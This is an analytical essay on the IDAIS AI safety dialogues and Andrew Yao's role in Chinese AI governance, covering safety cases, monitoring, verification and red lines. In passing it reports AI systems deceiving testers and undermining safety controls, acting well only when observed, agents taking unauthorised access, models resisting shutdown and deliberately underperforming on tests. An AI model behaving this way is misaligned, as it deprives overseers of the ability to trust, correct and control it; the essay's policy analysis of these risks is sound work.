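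The company would have to test the imagined model regularly for worrying abilities. Regulators would already have set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. The signatories gave no examples, but one threshold might be that the model solves laboratory problems as well as a trained biologist. Below the threshold, limited testing would be enough. If the model passed it halfway through training, the state could forbid the company to train it further or release it until independent experts approved a safety case.

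The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists in general that the developer has designed a safe system. They wanted more than tests because tests give only a coarse understanding of a model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, similarly distinguishes testing from verifying that a model is safe. Companies often test for dangerous abilities that they hope not to find.

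In a very simple safety case, the model might wrongly answer one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate monitoring program might miss one in 100 of those answers. If the two failures are independent, ten dangerous requests in a million get through. But a trick that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. If it always does, the number rises to 1,000. The experts would work mostly on assumptions like independence. They would also need to know how many failures are acceptable, and the signatories didn't propose a figure. For the most advanced systems, the company would also have to describe its own incentives, such as whether anyone there gains by delaying an unsafe release.

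Outside auditors would then check the company's claims before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. Monitoring would continue after release, partly because a model may behave unexpectedly once it interacts with other AI systems. Automatic checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the case assumed that the model has no access to laboratory robots and a customer connects it to one, the model should shut down safely. Like the shutdown demanded at Ditchley, this safeguard stops working once the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy without the checks.

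The framework would stop most work at the frontier if it were applied strictly. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI doesn't exist yet, so it is hard to see how a developer could make a high-confidence case for such a system. A looser reading could let companies write reports without proving that their systems are safe. The official Chinese translation makes this a little more likely, because it uses three different terms for "safety case", which mean roughly an argument, an example and a report.

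### Checking the claims of companies and states

Safety cases are of little use to other countries if only the developer can check them. The third proposal is therefore for independent research into verification. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it through global funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. (The earlier demand for a third of research budgets does not appear.)

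At first, the methods would let a state check a developer's test results and whether its promised safeguards are in place. Later, states might use the methods on each other, for instance to check whether a rival has declared its large training runs. The signatories listed three kinds of tools: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The software and the chips could work together. An auditor would test a model and record a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if the file does. The data centre's chips would later report the fingerprint of the model they are running. If the two match, the auditor knows that customers are getting the model that passed, and the company never has to hand over the file. The method depends on chips that the owner can't tamper with, and it can't detect undeclared data centres.

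The signatories pointed out that trusted verification has allowed hostile states to make agreements before. Arms control is the obvious precedent, but a model that fits on a few disks is harder to inspect than missile silos, which can be counted from satellites. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article from Tsinghua, Dong asks, much like the Venice signatories, for independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also warns that it would be naive to expect verification to take the politics out of technology, since people will still dispute where the red lines are and where the test data came from. That seems right, because states have to agree on a promise before anyone can verify whether they have kept it.

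The Venice statement is vague about the danger. The signatories used the word "catastrophic" six times without describing a catastrophe. They named loss of control and malicious use as causes and referred to the Beijing red lines for the rest. This vagueness may have helped 31 people agree, but it gives a sceptical official little reason to act. The next two meetings were more specific, first about loss of control and then about malicious use.

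### Shanghai and the evidence of deception

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC, the city's annual AI conference. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, this time including Ya-Qin Zhang. Two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps write Chinese AI standards, and one co-founded the Chinese AI company StepFun. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but isn't on the list, although two of his researchers are.

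Their statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus, is mainly about deception. The Beijing red line on deception had treated it as something to prevent in future systems. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some present systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", citing several examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the main change from earlier statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI isn't a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the statement, but the comparison is accurate.

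The signatories made a weaker claim about escape, which was that there is growing evidence that advanced future systems "may" deceive people and escape their control. The difference matters because a model can undermine a safety measure in a test and still be far from able to survive on its own. Published examples from that period came mostly from tests that researchers had designed to look for such behaviour, so they are poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Later events have made the claim about present systems more credible. The OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to the company's own infrastructure in July 2026 were doing real work, whatever their aims.

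If models can mislead the people who test them, a good test result means less. The signatories made three demands in response:

- Developers should have to give assurance of safety, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses) and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on verifiable red lines for what AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
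- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety isn't something a company adds to a finished model.

The red lines in the second demand apply to behaviour, whereas most of the Beijing lines applied to abilities. Behaviour is easier to verify, and a model no longer breaks the rule by being able to do something it never does. But a behavioural line gives no warning, because the system has already acted by the time anyone sees a violation. Deception also weakens the first demand, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of observation could pass both the evaluations and the monitoring. Safety by design is the best answer to that problem, but it is also the furthest from being ready.

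The Shanghai AI Laboratory was already turning such ideas into tests. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory published a risk framework that same week, which the two organisations had written together. It set red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including deception and self-replication, and the laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. It is hard to tell how much the dialogues influenced this framework or that September's call for global red lines. The laboratory's framework looks like the Venice framework in practice, but Zhou had proposed "yellow lines" as warnings at WAIC in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The word "verifiable" also appears in the call for global red lines, which Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) quotes.

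After their discussions, the scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom the organisers didn't name. Around the same time, Yao and Hinton met separately with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official summary of that meeting doesn't list the risks they discussed.

### London and the turn to misuse

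The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yao, Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and many other AI researchers signed the resulting declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua's accounts of the meeting don't mention any briefing of officials.

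The declaration, reproduced in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about people who misuse AI and mentions loss of control only near the end. The signatories limited it to "non-state actors", such as criminal groups and lone individuals. That was probably good diplomacy, because the United States and China can both oppose terrorists without admitting anything about their own cyberattacks or discussing who polices governments.

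The signatories argued that AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm and increases the harm a skilled person can cause. They described the danger much more concretely than in Venice, as attacks that could shut down hospitals, water supplies, the electrical grid or air traffic control. They forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

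Their first priorities for cyberattacks are to protect critical infrastructure and build each leading country's own capacity to test models. Models above certain levels of cyber capability would have to be tested before release, and their developers might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted to codify this "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get the model first and repair the flaws it finds before attackers can use it. Governments and companies would share signs of attacks. Over the longer term, public money would help pay for replacing old systems, rewriting code in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and proving mathematically that important programs behave as intended.

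Governments have since done a little of this. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Donald Trump signed an executive order in early June that asks developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, which the signatories had considered insufficient. At a summit in May, the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI safety, paused since 2024. Chatham House links these steps to the recent limited release of models with advanced cyber abilities and doesn't mention the declaration as a factor.

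The biological warning is on a slower timeline. The signatories wrote that in two years, leading models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. Controlled studies found that models gave people substantial help with virology protocols beyond what they could get from the internet alone. The Beijing red line on weapons lacked a baseline of this kind. The signatories also wanted governments to measure the help models give to experts and to non-experts, a distinction the red line did not make.

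For models that companies run themselves, the signatories recommended better refusals, identity checks and monitoring. For models with published weights, where users can remove such safeguards, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admitted that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a problem Yao had worked on in 2024. Finally, they called for tiered oversight, like that for biological laboratories, so that developers don't make the most serious judgements alone.

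Near the end, they appealed to the industry's self-interest by comparing an AI catastrophe to Chernobyl, which damaged nuclear power for decades. Their figures for what is at stake were probably not calculated, and they differ between versions. The English version gives "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

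### Evidence on the London forecast

The forecast runs until April 2027, and its wording will make it hard to score. "Certain" capabilities could mean one or many. "Minimal capacity" might refer to skill or to money, and the Chinese translation has "extremely limited resources", which would include a skilled hacker with little money. People could also "gain access" to an ability without using it.

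The signatories wrote that AI could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, the forecast depends on who can use such models. In June, Chatham House described the recent release of models with advanced cyber abilities as limited. A limited release would have kept the models away from most unskilled attackers.

In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) said that malicious use of AI in cyberspace had grown from a research curiosity into an industrial-scale capability in eighteen months. It reported that criminals and state-affiliated groups were attempting to use both proprietary and open-weight models to carry out attacks from start to finish. These attempts may not have succeeded, however, and the forecast doesn't cover state-backed groups.

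The forecast looks plausible but unconfirmed. Whether an unskilled group will, by April 2027, carry out an attack that only a state could once have managed probably depends less on the best models than on how soon a comparable model is released with published weights or weak safeguards.

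## Yao's own views and role in Chinese AI governance

Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements, but a signature shows only that he could accept the text. His speeches and interviews are a better guide to his views. Some of his own warnings are at least as alarming as those in the statements, but he proposes milder remedies, mostly research.

Profiles of Yao sometimes blur his own views with those in joint statements. TIME called him "vocal" about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks autonomously or help make weapons of mass destruction. This description matches two of the Beijing red lines so closely that it probably comes from the joint statement.

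### Speeches and interviews, 2021 to 2025

In December 2021 Yao spoke at a forum on AI governance. According to *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021), he wanted AI theory to turn towards powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection. He also argued that a "balanced and inclusive" system of governance would make AI more useful and more secure. The reported remarks include nothing about catastrophe. Song and Luan call him the chair of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which slightly overstates his role. He chairs the institute's academic committee, and the policy scholar Xue Lan is its dean, according to Tsinghua's introduction to its translation of the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues.

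By July 2024, Yao was much blunter. At the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), he said that people had suddenly found a way to "create a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He added that there was no question about it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the passage at length. The Beijing signatories had been more cautious four months earlier, although Yao's prediction applies only if nobody acts. He named two possible causes, the nature of the computer and malicious people. The Venice signatories made the same division between loss of control and misuse two months later.

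He also talked about more ordinary dangers at the conference. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reports his view that AI amplifies the risks of the internet and makes data security 100 times harder to manage. The number is surely rhetorical. He reasoned that the risk grows with computing power, because machines can now solve problems that used to be out of reach. This is a natural worry for a cryptographer, since most ciphers are safe only while breaking them takes more computation than anyone has. Yao cited Turing for the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. He concluded that computer scientists can't deal with the problem alone and need governments, lawyers and economists. He also took part in I-AIIG's own forum on governing frontier AI at the conference, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial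 Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024).

Yao made his most developed argument about remedies in March 2025, as reported by the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报, 2025). He argued that AI has so far been an experimental science, in which researchers have many achievements and a lot of data but still don't understand why any of it works. Without that understanding, he said, they can't tell where a system stops being safe, so a model that invents answers may leave weak points in critical applications. He wanted more theory to find those limits.

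He then rejected the idea that people must choose between developing AI and making it safe. He said the two are ultimately one, because whoever designs the safest AI can win the market. That is plausible for invented answers, since a hospital or a bank will pay for a model that gives fewer of them. It is much less plausible for loss of control, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. The Venice statement, which Yao had signed six months earlier, treats AI safety as a public good, and markets tend to undersupply public goods. His two positions are hard to reconcile unless he meant only commercial uses, or only the long run.

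In June 2025 Yao said, according to the South China Morning Post, that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, quotes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, along with his call for attention to "existential risks". MIRI collected the most encouraging Chinese statements it could find, so its list is a poor guide to how often Yao talks like this. His remark is stronger than the Shanghai Consensus of the following month, whose signatories wrote only that advanced future systems "may" deceive people.

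That July, Yao complained to Yicai Global that AI lacks theoretical guarantees. This helps to explain why deception would worry him, since developers have no proof to rely on if a model can fool their tests. In the same interview, he said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, was arriving faster than expected. He was more reserved than the year before about whether it would escape control, and attributed the worry to "several experts". He said that people everywhere could live better as long as safety governance was done well.

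He also promoted Shanghai as a centre for that governance, arguing that the timing, location and people were all favourable and that the city could attract experts from overseas. Yao has an interest in promoting the city, because he runs an institute there that had just helped host an IDAIS meeting. His claim is still reasonable if it is about hosting meetings, which a city can do without having any power over the developers.

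Yao has proposed only one remedy in technical detail, and it concerns biology. *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI* (Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports that he warned a scientists' forum in Yunnan in December 2025 that someone could use a language model to help synthesise harmful DNA. He proposed screening systems that combine biology with cryptography, like the one he had worked on in 2024. The screening takes place at the company that makes the DNA, so it works whichever model the customer used and whether or not anyone understands that model. It does not address dangers that don't involve a DNA supplier.

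### The AI scientist at WAIC 2026

At WAIC on 18 July 2026, Yao appeared with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography who had received the 2025 Turing Award. According to 愛傳媒's *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of mainland news reports, Yao predicted that AI would be completely different in five years. He said it would form hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the results and draw conclusions, and so might become a scientist in its own right.

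The problems he drew from this mostly concerned careers and institutions. He thought human scientists would find it harder to prove their worth as standards rose. Even MIT and Tsinghua would keep their lead only if they adapted quickly, and some start-ups might overtake large research institutes. At a separate forum on universities, he expected the structure of higher education to change within three to five years. Students would need critical thinking, creativity and emotional understanding more than memorised knowledge, and people would work with AI in teams instead of using it as a tool.

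The digest includes no safety warning from Yao, China's best-known signatory of the IDAIS statements. He may have given one that the reporters left out, and a forum on science is not an obvious place for it. But his subject was close to one of his own red lines. An AI scientist that researches AI would be doing the kind of self-improvement that the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid without human approval and assistance. By contrast, Xi Jinping had opened the conference the day before with a speech about keeping AI under control. 魏, 周 and colleagues (2026) quote his view that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua.

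### How CnAISDA came about

Yao's most direct link to official policy is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The idea grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes. Singer and colleagues, who did dozens of interviews for their history of the association, found no sign of a Chinese equivalent until June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. In July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and some put up websites that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

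The government backed a network, CnAISDA, instead of choosing a single institution. CnAISDA appeared in public in February 2025, at a Paris AI Action Summit side event that I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted. Singer and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, a date sometimes mistakenly given for CnAISDA's founding.

Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a body under the industry ministry and stands out for having little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services, or to represent the "development" half of the name, which comes first in Chinese but second in English.

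The association has some government backing, though outsiders don't know how much. Fu Ying wrote at the launch that it had government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, said the same at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Concordia AI describes Huo's statement as the first public confirmation by an official.

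Yao's exact role in CnAISDA is less clear than some accounts suggest. MIRI lists him among the association's leaders, citing Singer and colleagues, but they name him as one of four notable figures "involved in building" it, along with Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng, and don't say he held a position in it. The safest description is that he helped to found CnAISDA, his institute co-hosted its launch, and he spoke at its WAIC session in 2025.

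Yao has a similar advisory role internationally. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, lists him, apparently as a senior adviser. Senior advisers are separate from the writing team, and more than 100 experts worked on the report, according to Xiao (2026) in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. The listing is therefore better evidence of his standing than of his influence on the text.

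### What the association can and cannot do

CnAISDA can speak for China at meetings of safety institutes, bring experts together and advise officials. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. It used a telephone number and address at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had started with a budget of £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

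CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do, and it can't make a company do anything. It also has trouble working with Americans. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, which may discourage cooperation with the whole network.

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative that borrows from the dialogues, or at least closely resembles them. The English text calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao and his co-signatories had used nearly the same term in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A regulator can hold a developer to a threshold but can do little with a general call for warnings.

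The association's session at WAIC in July 2025 was the first main forum or plenary there to focus on safety. Its most concrete product was a revised set of voluntary commitments, which 22 Chinese companies had signed, up from 17. The companies promise to have safety teams, test their models and take part in international discussions. The revision also made the commitment on frontier safety research vaguer, replacing the mention of AI agents and robots with a reference to risks in undefined "frontier fields". Concordia AI found the published examples of company practice rather generic.

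### Evidence of influence on policy

Yao has access to officials. Xi has praised his work in a letter, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, and officials heard presentations at two of the IDAIS meetings. Singer and colleagues point out that academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China, so his access matters more than it would in many countries. But nobody has published an account of Yao persuading an official of anything. When the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, studied AI in April 2025, the expert who briefed them was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University.

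Official statements have moved closer to Yao's views. The readout of that Politburo session referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi repeated that list and told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September, China's main AI standards body published a new version of its safety framework, which MIRI quotes. The framework warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models. It also covers reports of models that resist shutdown or deliberately do badly in tests. Much of this resembles the IDAIS statements.

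In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a Chinese science ministry document already called for AI to remain "always under human control." Xue Lan, who later signed IDAIS statements, chaired the committee that wrote it. Members of this circle may therefore have influenced policy through ordinary domestic channels, even without the dialogues.

Chinese leaders may also not mean the same thing by the words. Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that AI should be an international public good, which sounds like the Venice statement but was about helping poorer countries get AI. An article from CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua that Fu Ying leads, argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between states. On that account, China's line that AI safety is a global public good is partly a claim that a few nations shouldn't monopolise the rules. Commenting on Xi's 2026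 speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it contained his first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. She doubted that it showed concern about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

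The change has other good explanations. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same collection that Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are near the frontier, Lu argues, the risks are more immediate, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with others' concerns. Singer and colleagues similarly think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly so that China would be represented in international discussions. Events have also played a part. Dong cites the British institute's August 2026 report on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests. Such incidents would probably have alarmed Chinese regulators even if IDAIS had never met.

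Xue Lan is more optimistic. In an interview described in 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he took the agreement between the United States and China to hold talks on AI as a sign that countries now have a consensus and the will to act. The article presents the agreement as a result of the consensus behind the *Science* paper, which Xue co-authored, but its only evidence is that the agreement came after the paper. The claim could be true, but the new cyber abilities of leading models explain the talks at least as well.

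Red lines have been adopted more in technical documents than in law. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of whose staff have signed IDAIS statements, included them in its risk framework, but it can revise that framework at any time. China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers to carry out safety assessments, but these mainly concern politically sensitive content. The government can clearly bind its AI companies when it cares enough, but it has so far required much less of them on catastrophic risk. Lu calls the current requirements on foundation models "modest", although Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects stricter testing before release.

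In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously China's leaders engaged with frontier safety at the next month's WAIC, and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mostly disappointing. Li Qiang's message was very similar to his message the year before. The conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan included joint safety testing and emergency response, but no government body publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. Xi's speech a year later engaged more seriously with frontier safety, but there is still no binding limit on dangerous capabilities.

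### Training AI talent while warning about AI

Yao leads Tsinghua University's College of AI, which says it aims for "major innovative breakthroughs" in AI's foundations and architecture. He also co-wrote "Meta Prompting for AGI Systems" in the same year as the *Science* paper, according to his Tsinghua publication list. A critic could reasonably say that he is helping to create the kind of AI he warned about.

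Outside observers tend to see him as a national asset. The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions* (2022) credited the Yao Class with a profound effect on the country's technology pioneers. *知彼知己* (陳, 2026), a commentary published in Taiwan, compares his classes to the Whampoa Military Academy, which trained many of China's twentieth-century commanders. It traces their influence to technical staff at Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and argues that Yao has made China less dependent on American universities for talent. If that is right, he has strengthened one side of the race that the IDAIS signatories want governments to restrain, and made it harder for the United States to slow that side down.

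Yao may not have sped up AI overall, since most of his students would probably have gone into computing anyway. To the extent that this is true, his teaching has done less harm, but he also deserves less credit for their companies.

The better defence is that people listen to Yao because of his teaching. Officials who want China to lead in AI have little reason to hear out someone who opposes that goal, but they can't easily dismiss a man who has spent twenty years training the country's engineers. His position also lets him hire people who work on safety, as IIIS did with Kaifeng Lyu, and introduce the subject to students who will later run laboratories. Xiao, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, makes the modest argument that regular unofficial talks between experts make it less likely that one government will mistake another's AI accident for an attack. These talks require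 people whom both sides trust, and Yao is well placed to take part because he has worked in both countries.

The defence is probably right about access, but keeping that access seems to limit what Yao asks for in his own name. In his reported remarks he asks for theory, screening systems, better governance and a larger role for Shanghai, all of which Chinese developers could accept without slowing down. The demands that would slow them down, such as shutting down systems or halting training, appear in texts he signed with foreigners. Fu Ying has gone further in protecting China's interests. In the article that announced CnAISDA, she defended open-source models, a Chinese strength, against Bengio's warnings about them. The evidence that the double role works would be much stronger if Yao asked in his own name, in China, for a limit that Chinese companies would dislike, and the government adopted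 it.
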